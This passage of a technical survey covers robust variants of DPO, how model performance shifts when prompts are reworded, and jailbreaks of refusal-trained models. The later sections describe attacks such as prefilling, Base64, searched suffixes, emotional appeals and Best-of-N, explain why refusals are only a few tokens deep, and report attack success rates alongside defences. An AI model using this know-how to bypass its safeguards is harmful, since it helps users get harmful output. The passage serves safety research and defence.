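In the main test of a preference shift, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to complete short emotional texts. A classifier scored each completion for fear and anger, and a mixture of the two scores determined which completion was preferred. The training mixture emphasised fear, and the researchers then moved the evaluation mixture gradually towards anger.

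DPO performed best when the evaluation resembled the training mixture and got much worse as the two diverged. WDPO and KLDPO each performed roughly the same throughout, and both beat DPO under the shift. Neither method has extra information about what the new users want, so their stability probably comes from fitting the training preferences less closely.

A second experiment used the reward model ArmoRM, which gives separate scores for qualities such as honesty and coherence. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on an equal mixture of two scores and evaluated it on five, three of which they had not used in training. They repeated this with three different training mixtures. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores each time.

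The results on general benchmarks look more impressive because the DPO baseline was weak. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KLDPO scored 75% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and 22% on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 62% and 3% for DPO. In Jian and Yang's experiments, plain DPO on the same model scored 75.4% and 19.5%. The training prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but KLDPO may mostly have prevented damage that a better-tuned DPO run would have avoided.

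The two groups also disagree about WDPO on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the IFEval score from 48% to as much as 52%, while Jian and Yang found that it lowered the score from 51.3% to 47.9%.

### Reweighting prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Mandal and colleagues, addresses shifts in the distribution of prompts, measured by total variation. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of training pairs, finds the weights that give the highest loss within a set total variation radius of equal weighting, and uses them to compute the gradient. In a batch of ten, each pair starts with 10% of the weight. With a radius of 0.1, all the weight of the pair with the lowest loss moves to the pair with the highest, which then counts double. The algorithm reweights existing prompts but doesn't create new ones.

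Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested it on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT Bench. They also trained separate reward models with the same kind of reweighting, and the last column of the table gives those models' average score on RewardBench.

| Radius | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench | Reward model, RewardBench |
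|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not robust) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 54.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 46.4 |

The best radius for DPO was 0.8 on one unfamiliar dataset and 0.4 on the other. A radius of 1.0 was best on familiar data, but choosing it would have lost almost 5 points on HHH Alignment. The reward models collapsed at radii that helped DPO.

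The gains on Unified-Feedback itself are also suspicious. A method that gives up some average performance for protection against shifts should do slightly worse on familiar data, but the score kept rising with the radius. The extra emphasis on hard pairs probably just helped the model learn the task.

### Reweighting groups

Group-robust methods apply the same idea to whole groups. In the earlier example, programmers wrote 90% of the training prompts and nurses wrote 10%. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 for programmers and 0.6 for nurses, which gives an overall average of 0.15. If an adversary can move 20% of the total weight, the nurses' share rises to 30% and the robust loss is 0.25. Training on the robust loss therefore puts more emphasis on improving the responses to nurses. Group-robust methods need a much smaller ambiguity set than KLDPO because the adversary can't concentrate weight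 on a few odd pairs, but the developer must know in advance which groups matter.

### Guarding only the preference probabilities

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that methods like KLDPO and WDPO are too cautious. An adversary who controls the whole distribution can put weight on prompts that users are unlikely to send, and the model is then optimized for them. Developers can observe prompts and responses and collect more of them, but preferences remain uncertain even with more data because people disagree and change their minds. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore guards only against errors in the preferences.

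It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. Such estimates can come from several annotators' votes or from a reward model. The adversary may replace $q$ with any probability $p$ that satisfies

$$(p - q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q),$$

and chooses the end of this range that contradicts the policy. If $q$ is 0.8, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the policy also favours the first response, the adversary lowers the probability to 0.67. If $q$ is 0.99, it falls only to 0.96. The method thus discourages confidence where annotators disagree and mostly leaves clear preferences alone. The calculation is exact and takes almost no extra time.

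With ordinary yes-or-no labels, though, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the right-hand side is zero and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. A developer can avoid this by replacing a label of 1 with, for example, 0.95, but this treats every pair as equally uncertain.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to turn health workers' priorities into reward functions for scheduling phone calls to mothers in India. With clean preferences, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% of comparisons with the reward functions in the training data, while DPO won 55.0%. With 30% label noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. DPO-PRO's large improvement with added noise is as odd as Dr. DPO's, and it suggests that the results of this test are noisy too.

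The complaint about unlikely prompts is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who look for such prompts.

### TPO's group and label protection

Jian and Yang's TPO (the T stands for "tri-level") uses three ambiguity sets, each with its own radius, for the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the preference labels. At every training step, the algorithm perturbs the prompts to raise the loss, shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses, and then updates the policy.

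The group part works like the example with nurses and programmers, and it limits the total variation distance between the new mix and the old one.

For the labels, the adversary may flip each one with a probability of up to $\rho$. If the probability of a flip is $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m,$$

because the logistic loss satisfies $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$. The adversary wants the largest value, so it flips as often as it can when the margin is positive and never when the margin is negative. The robust loss is therefore

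$$\ell_{\text{TPO}}(m) = -\log \sigma(m) + \rho \max(m, 0).$$

The penalty eventually outweighs the gain from widening the margin. The slope for a positive margin is $-\sigma(-m) + \rho$, which is zero when $\sigma(-m) = \rho$, or

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0.05, the target margin is 2.94, which means the implicit reward gives the preferred response a 95% chance of winning. That is as confident as a policy should be if one label in 20 could change. The target margin is 4.60 when $\rho$ is 0.01 and 1.39 when $\rho$ is 0.2. When $\rho$ is 0.5 or higher, the target margin is zero, so the policy learns no preference.

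With beta at 0.1, a margin of 2.94 corresponds to a gap of 29.4 nats between the two responses' log-ratios. Like IPO, this loss sets a target only for this gap, so it limits overconfidence but does not prevent likelihood displacement.

The penalty isn't new either, since for positive margins it is the same as the loss of conservative DPO, an earlier variant that assumes each label has a fixed probability of being wrong. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with 40% of the labels flipped, conservative DPO ranked 55.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO.

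Rewriting the rDPO loss in the same way gives $\ell(m) - \varepsilon m/(1-2\varepsilon)$, whose second term rewards a large margin, whereas TPO penalises one. They differ because rDPO is meant to recover confident preferences from faulty training labels, while TPO's penalty is meant to prepare the model for future users who may disagree with correct labels.

### How TPO perturbs prompts

Jian and Yang add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings of the prompt $h$ and leave the responses unchanged. The algorithm looks for the perturbation that maximises

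$$\ell_{\text{TPO}}(h + \delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert \delta \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert^2 \le 2\rho_X.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the penalty for moving the prompt and $\rho_X$ is the prompt radius. Solving the exact Wasserstein problem would require finding the best $\gamma$ at each step, but Jian and Yang fix it in advance to save time. Training then lowers the loss on the perturbed prompt.

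In the main experiments, the search for $\delta$ starts at zero and takes a single step of 0.001 times the gradient. If the gradient has a length of 1, the prompt moves by 0.001 and its loss rises by about 0.001. A step this small makes the method close to WDPO's gradient penalty. It smooths the loss around the training prompts but explores very little beyond them.

Jian and Yang also run the reference policy on the perturbed prompt. The DPO margin compares the two policies, so it doesn't change when a perturbation lowers both policies' probability of refusing by the same factor. TPO can therefore reduce weaknesses that training introduces, but its loss doesn't reflect weaknesses the two policies share.

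### TPO's benchmark

Jian and Yang built their main benchmark from short social-media texts about emotions. Each prompt is the first four tokens of a text. The model generates eight completions for each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a preference pair. In training, the score is 80% fear and 20% anger.

In the group shift, six groups of similar examples each make up between 3% and 40% of the training data, but have equal shares of the test data. The prompt shift replaces at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, and only six words, such as "happy" and "afraid", can be replaced. The preference shift changes the score to 80% anger and 20% fear. The combined test applies all three shifts. The table gives the share of pairs in this test that the implicit reward ranks correctly, averaged over three training runs.

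| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 76.4% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.3% | 75.2% | 85.5% | 79.1% |
| WDPO | 84.2% | 78.8% | 86.7% | 81.2% |
| TPO | 85.3% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 83.2% |

On Qwen, TPO beat DPO by 2.7 points on average and 3.5 points in the worst group. These gains are probably real, although TPO's worst-group result had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. On Llama, the gains were 0.9 and 0.6 points, about as large as the variation between DPO runs.

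Plain DPO also beat both WDPO and Dr. DPO on Llama and ranked higher than they did on average across all the tests. Training with a robust objective doesn't reliably make a model more robust, even on a benchmark designed to show the benefit.

Jian and Yang also trained Qwen with each part of TPO switched on alone. On data with no shift, the group part, which is meant to protect the worst group, left that group at 77.3%, compared with 77.8% for DPO. The prompt part raised it to 83.8%. In the combined test, the prompt part alone reached 79.7%, almost the same as the full method. Under the preference shift, the prompt part did better than the label part. Most of the improvement in the worst group seems to come from smoothing the loss around the prompts, which helps whether or not the prompts change.

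Larger models gained more. Llama-3.2-3B's average over the four shifts rose from 84.0% to 89.2%, and Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 76.1% to 80.0%. But with no shift, DPO scored lower on these models than on the smaller ones from the same families. Either the test pairs were harder or the training settings were poorly suited to the 3-billion-parameter models. If the settings were the problem, better ones might have closed some of the gap.

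In a separate test, Jian and Yang poisoned the training data by flipping labels. When they flipped pairs at random, rDPO did best, as one would expect. When they flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates and TPO did best at high ones.

### Choosing a radius

All of these methods require the developer to decide how much change to prepare for. If the radius is too small, the model isn't protected against the shift that happens, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at everything else. The right value depends on future users, so the developer can't determine it from the training data.

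Jian and Yang chose their radii by accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution. This is fairer than tuning on the shifted test data, and a real developer could do it, but it selects the radii that work best on familiar prompts. The largest prompt radius they considered was 0.01, which limits the perturbation of the whole prompt to a length of 0.14. They found that a large label radius reduced accuracy.

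The theory is little help with this choice. Jian and Yang, like Xu and colleagues, prove their results for log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, minus a normalising term, whereas a real language model learns its features during training. The proofs also assume that the data cover every relevant difference between responses, even under the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. Under these assumptions, TPO's error falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group, which had only 3% of the training data in the benchmark.

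These theorems bound the distance between the trained policy and the best policy for the chosen ambiguity set. A jailbreak outside that set may still work even on the best policy.

### No attacks in the evaluations

The evaluations of these methods measure rankings, rewards, win rates and general ability, but not the success rate of jailbreaks or prompt injections. The closest test is the safety category of RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model scores the safe response higher, not whether a policy generates it. Mandal and colleagues tested their robust reward models on it. The ordinary model scored 81.0, while the robust one scored 80.9 at a radius of 0.2 and 71.2 at a radius of 0.4.

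Some of the methods could still help against attacks that are included in the training data. Suppose a developer adds a few hundred jailbreak prompts with refusals as the preferred responses, and the policy at first ranks the refusals below the rejected responses. KLDPO would give these pairs more weight and Dr. DPO would give them less, so the two resulting models should differ in how well they resist those jailbreaks. None of these papers reports that experiment.

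## Prompts reworded without a change of meaning

DPO trains a model on each request only as it is worded in the dataset. Language models of all kinds answer some rewordings of a request much worse than others, and training them to be consistent has so far helped only a little. Very little evidence isolates the effect of DPO, because most researchers have compared finished models that also differ in many other ways.

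### Worst-prompt performance

Suppose a user could phrase a request in several ways, all fluent and all with the same meaning. The worst-prompt performance is the model's lowest score over these wordings, averaged over $N$ requests:

$$\text{worst} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min_i\, s(x_{ij})$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the $i$-th wording of request $j$, and $s$ is the score of the model's response. This is close to the adversarial risk defined earlier, with a short list of paraphrases instead of a distance limit.

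A model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four wordings has the same average as one that scores 70 on all of them, but its worst-prompt performance is 10 rather than 70. Average sensitivity is usually the standard deviation of the scores across wordings, so a model that fails on every wording has a sensitivity of zero. Accuracy under typos is measured on prompts that contain mistakes, and researchers usually average it over a whole test instead of taking the lowest score for each question.

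### RobustAlpacaEval

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built the benchmark RobustAlpacaEval from 100 varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo then judged how likely each model's response was to be better than GPT-4 Turbo's own response. A score of 50% means the two responses are equally good.

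| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 4.4% | 15.3% | 36.6% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% | 12.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 21.8% | 45.3% | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.4% | 19.5% | 43.5% | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.8% | 24.0% | 52.1% | 16.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% | 19.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% | 15.6 |

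Llama-2-70B matched GPT-4 Turbo on the prompt wordings where it did best but lost badly on those where it did worst. The larger models were not more consistent across wordings. Gemma-1.1-2B had a small standard deviation, but this is partly because it lost nearly every comparison, so its results could not vary much.

The worst score falls as researchers try more wordings. For Llama-2-70B it was 29.2% with one wording, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with all eleven. The last few wordings were still lowering it by about half a point each, so the true worst score is at most 9.4%.

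Chance can also widen the gap between the best and worst results. As an extreme case, suppose wording had no effect and each response either won or lost, with a 29% chance of winning. Eleven responses would then include at least one win 98% of the time, and almost always at least one loss. The judge's scores are probabilities rather than wins and losses, so the effect here should be smaller. Running the original wording eleven times would measure the effect of chance.

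Bad wordings are hard to recognise in advance. Only 2% of the requests had the same worst wording for all three Llama models. How predictable a prompt's text was to a model didn't indicate how well the model would respond. A small network trained on Llama-2-7B's internal states did little better than guessing. When Cao and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B its own best and worst wordings of a request, it picked the better one 59% of the time.

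### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice tests, altering the questions without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging alteration of each type, averaged over the six tests. Padding means extra characters, such as quotation marks or blank lines, around the prompt.

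| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model's performance, while paraphrases had almost no effect on any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average drop under three word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

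Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration to the prompts changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. For most of those models, differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variation in whether an answer was correct. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they treat that share as an upper limit on the effect of the alterations.

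The small losses from paraphrasing are consistent with RobustAlpacaEval's results because the two benchmarks take the worst case at different stages. Romanou and colleagues average over all the questions and then pick the worst type of change, while Cao and colleagues pick the worst wording of each request and then average. Suppose a test has two questions, each worded two ways, and the model answers only the first question correctly with wording A and only the second with wording B. Both wordings score 50%, so the first method gives no gap, while the second gives a worst score of 0% and a best score of 100%.

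Sadrieh (2026) tested four small models on 11 tasks in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. On average, comparing whole-task scores missed 54% of the gap between the best and worst wordings of individual examples. A model whose average score drops little under paraphrasing may therefore still do much worse on a particular request when it is reworded.

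### SFT, DPO and RLHF under changing prompts

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research, used harmful requests to compare training methods, which none of these benchmarks was designed to do. It covered seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Three had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT): Vicuna-7B, Zephyr-7B-SFT and Mistral-7B-SFT-Constitutional-AI. Two had DPO (Zephyr-7B-DPO and Mistral-7B-Anthropic), and two had RLHF (Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct).

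The 520 requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection. Machado and colleagues switched three elements of the prompt on and off:

- an "alignment prompt", a system prompt that for most models asked for caution and harmlessness
- an "instruction template", which tells the model to open with a phrase of agreement if it knows the answer and otherwise to say that it doesn't
- an attack, which was either Base64 encoding, an emotional appeal, a suffix found by automated search, or Best-of-N, which makes 100 random changes to the text and keeps the most harmful response

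A system prompt or a formatting requirement changes what the model is told to do, so the study measures sensitivity to prompt changes broader than paraphrase.

A judge model rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and a rating of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. Machado and colleagues compared pairs of configurations with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one configuration's ratings tend to be higher than the other's. The test assumes the two sets of ratings are independent, but both cover responses to the same 520 requests, so a paired test would have been more suitable.

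With Base64, removing the instruction template significantly changed the ratings of all seven models, and removing the alignment prompt changed those of four of the six models with data. Machado and colleagues reject the hypothesis that a model's ASR stays the same across prompt configurations. Some difference is expected because one of the changes is an attack, but the size of the differences is informative. This table shows the ASR for the two Zephyr models, with the alignment prompt always on.

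| Attack | SFT, with template | DPO, with template | SFT, no template | DPO, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 96% | 12% | 0% | under 1% |
| Emotional appeal | 85% | 9% | 49% | 23% |
| Searched suffix | 95% | 19% | 54% | 33% |
| Best-of-N | 73% | 34% | 36% | 51% |

The DPO model was much safer than the SFT model whenever the template was present. With the template and no attack, it complied with 20% of the requests, while the SFT model complied with 80%. Without the template, the DPO model's advantage shrank, and under Best-of-N it did worse than the SFT model.

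For all the attacks except Base64, the template made the SFT model more likely to comply and the DPO model less likely. Perhaps the DPO model used the option to decline that the template provided. Without the template, all seven models scored close to zero on Base64, so they probably couldn't decode the text.

A developer who tested only one configuration could therefore conclude that DPO had cut the attack success rate by 84 points or raised it by 15.

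The tables also contain errors that make small differences untrustworthy. A second table gives the Best-of-N rates with the template as 100% for SFT and 85% for DPO, instead of 73% and 34%. In the alignment-prompt tests, five of the six rows with data for the searched suffix are identical to those for the emotional appeal, including the p-values. Machado and colleagues repeated the evaluation with another judge, Llama Guard, and describe the results as similar. But under the emotional appeal with the template, the rates with Llama Guard were 6% for SFT and 4% for DPO, a gap of 2 points instead of 76. Llama Guard was unstable in these tests and sometimes produced unusable output, so it isn't clear which judge was right.

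### What the Zephyr pair isolates

Zephyr-7B-DPO is Zephyr-7B-SFT after a further stage of DPO training. The two models share a base model and supervised data, so comparing them isolates the effect of that whole stage. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference data or the additional training. That would require a third model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same data by another method, such as imitating the preferred responses. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from one training run.

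The other comparisons have more confounds. The two Mistral models share a base model, but their fine-tuning data may differ. With the template, Base64 had an ASR of 8% against the DPO model and 85% against the SFT model, but the emotional appeal had nearly the same ASR against both (15% and 17%). Machado and colleagues found that the two RLHF models varied least across prompts. But both are Llama models that Meta trained on its own data, so their lower variation may have nothing to do with RLHF.

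Even the random seed used in pretraining can affect which prompts a model fails on. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 base models with a billion parameters each the same SFT and DPO training. They trained each base model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested all 150 resulting models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The per-prompt rates of non-refusal had a correlation of 0.98 for two models from the same pretraining run, and 0.81 for two models from different runs on the same pretraining data. So two DPO-trained models can fail on noticeably different prompts even when every deliberate choice in their training was the same. This can affect a comparison between Zephyr and Llama, but not one within the Zephyr pair.

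### Before-and-after tests

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a training stage is to measure the same model before and after it. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, did this for supervised fine-tuning. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tested them on paraphrases of that instruction. Fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of their scores by 54–71% for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but made no clear difference at 8 billion.

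The result also depended on the scoring method. On a product-search task, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible labels. Its average accuracy was similar either way.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that conventionally instruction-tuned models were often more sensitive to spelling errors, rewording and changes of format than their base models. Llama-3-8B was more sensitive after tuning on every dataset tested. A DPO-trained model may therefore inherit much of its sensitivity from the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO.

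*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) follows models through the DPO stage, but it tests sensitivity to features of a supplied text, such as how many words it shares with the question, rather than to rewordings of a request. In most of the models, DPO undid the sensitivities that supervised fine-tuning had introduced, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the sensitivity to shared words. Whether DPO raised or lowered a sensitivity broadly depended on whether the preferred or the rejected responses in the DPO data had more of the feature. If the same holds for wording, the choice of preference pairs could matter more than the loss function.

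Jian and Yang's synonym test, described earlier, used reworded prompts with DPO-trained models, but it measured how well the implicit reward ranked stored responses, not what the models wrote.

### Training for consistency

Without further training, Cao and colleagues had the model average its next-token probabilities over all the paraphrases of a request, so that every wording led to the same response. This raised Llama-2-70B's worst score from 9.4% to 31.4%, slightly above its previous average, but lowered Llama-2-13B's average from 24.0% to 17.3%. The method also multiplies the computation needed. Letting the models rewrite the prompts themselves lowered their average scores by 10 to 14 points.

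Sadrieh instead trained models on several wordings of each example. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings had gradients of opposite sign for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their magnitude by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of the values in each wording's gradient. For each parameter, it then averages only the values whose sign has the larger total. If three wordings give a parameter gradients of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, the ordinary average is 0.1, while Prompt-TIES uses 0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random.

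On 11 tasks absent from training, these methods nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example in the two smallest models. They had no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. The methods also did little to improve results on the worst wording of a task as a whole. Some of the consistency was of little use, since in one example the model gave the same wrong answer to every wording. Mixing all the wordings at random during training gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs.

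Another approach changes the model's internal representation of the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, write $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning. For nearby states, the difference in the log-probability of the next token $y$ is limited by

$$\big|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big| \;\lesssim\; \big\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \big\rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert.$$

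Liu and Chu found that models with up to 4 billion parameters move the internal states of reworded prompts further apart from layer to layer, which raises the limit on how much difference the rewording can make. A high limit doesn't guarantee a large difference, but the measured sensitivity fell when they forced the states of the two prompts to coincide at one layer.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, use this distance in a method called latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP). They found that paraphrases on which Llama-2-13B-Chat did badly tended to lie further from the original prompt, though the correlation was only 0.36. LAP looks for the largest perturbation $\delta$ of the hidden states that barely changes the loss on the stored response:

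$$\max_{\delta}\, \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

$J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the losses without and with the perturbation. LAP then trains the model to give the stored response despite the perturbation. TPO, by contrast, perturbs prompt embeddings to raise the loss. LAP's limit on the loss is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, but it also rules out perturbations that imitate the worst paraphrases, on which the model fails.

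Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, LAP raised the worst win rate on RobustAlpacaEval from 1.4% to 2.0% for Llama-3-8B, from about 0% to 1.6% for Mistral-7B and from about 0% to 4.0% for Llama-2-13B, which Fu and Barez tested on only 40 requests. Training Llama-3-8B to give matching responses to paraphrases produced a higher worst win rate than LAP, 3.1%, but lowered the average win rate. After LAP, Llama-3-8B's best win rate was still 48 points above its worst.

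Fu and Barez also applied DPO to Llama-3-8B after either supervised fine-tuning or LAP. The worst win rate was 4.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 5.1% with LAP. The average win rates differed more, at 24.6% and 31.5% respectively.

Their results also allow a rough comparison of the supervised model before and after DPO. Its worst win rate rose from 1.4% to 4.8%, its average from 15.4% to 24.6% and its best from 47.2% to 61.0%. The rise in the worst score could easily be variation between experiments, since LAP's worst score on Llama-3-8B was 2.0% in one experiment and 5.0% in another. The other two gains are too large to explain that way, so DPO probably improved responses to most wordings but did much less for the worst ones.

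## Jailbreaks of models trained to refuse with DPO

To teach refusal with DPO, developers pair each harmful request with a refusal marked as preferred and a compliant answer marked as rejected. This usually makes jailbreaks less successful but rarely prevents them all. Researchers offer two main explanations. One is that the model learns to refuse only in the first few words of its response, so it complies if an attack gets it past those words. The other is that jailbreak prompts differ too much from the requests in the safety data.

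### Refusal in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, refuses harmful requests. Given 330 such requests, the model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues. Safety training can therefore make a model do well on standard tests by changing only how its responses begin.

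Llama-2-7B-Chat seems to have learned the shortcut of refusing mainly through its first few tokens. When predicting the text of harmful answers, it differed from the base model mostly in those tokens. That leaves it open to prefilling, in which an attacker supplies the start of the model's response. Prefilling requires open weights or an interface that allows it. It succeeded 42% of the time with five tokens and 57% with 40.

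The DPO loss permits the same shortcut, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens:

$$g(y) = \sum_t g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the change in the log-probability of token $t$, given the tokens before it. In the earlier example, a margin of 4 required a gap of 40 nats. The policy could create that gap by lowering the log-probability of the harmful answer's first token by 40 nats and leaving every later token as likely as before. The loss would be the same as if the drop were spread evenly across the answer's tokens, but an attacker who supplied the first token would undo the whole drop.

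Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training might lead to the shortcut. If a model gives a token probability $p$, raising that token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times as much. After the first few words of a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model already gives the later tokens fairly high probabilities, so their gradients are small. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability close to 1, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to language-model training in general, including RLHF.

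The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues count a probability of around 0.5 as high for ordinary text, and at 0.5 the factor $1-p$ is still 0.5. The model should therefore learn more slowly from later tokens, but it should still learn something. DPO can also teach refusal that extends deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO did. The ratio was 2.7 between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

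A model whose refusals are shallow can apparently still detect that a response is harmful while continuing to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response. The model's hidden states at that marker separated harmful text from harmless text more clearly the further the response had gone.

### Teaching the model to stop partway

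Ordinary safety data contains no examples of a model that starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses. Qi and colleagues wrote such "recovery examples", each consisting of a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, using a harmful opening half the time, along with harmless examples to preserve its other abilities.

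| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The win rate on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Suffix attacks also succeeded less often, presumably because attackers usually search for a suffix that makes the model begin its response by agreeing, but 19% of them still worked.

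Depth alone doesn't fully describe what the model learned, because its protection was strongest against the kind of interruption it had been trained on. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples, then placed 25 tokens of harmful text either at the start of a response or at a random point inside a refusal. At the start, the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a model trained on plain refusals. Inside a refusal, it succeeded 18.4% of the time. Training on these harder insertions reduced the second rate to 2.7%.

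All of these repairs used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't settle whether DPO would learn as much from the same examples.

### DOOR: replacing the DPO loss

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that it would not. They apply the DPO gradient, derived earlier, to a refusal $y_w$ and a harmful answer $y_l$, and raise two objections.

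Their first objection is that the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely, which weakens the push towards refusing even if the refusal has become no more likely. The second is likelihood displacement, in which training can make unrelated text more likely and the refusal less likely.

Their replacement, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), gives each response its own term:

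$$\ell_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_w \mid x,\, y_{l,<k}\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, g(y_l)\big)$$

The left-hand term is supervised fine-tuning on the refusal. Here $y_{l,<k}$ is the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random length, so the training examples are recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. The right-hand term, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference policy. Its gradient weight is $2\sigma(\beta g(y_l))$, which starts at 1 and decreases as the harmful answer becomes less likely.

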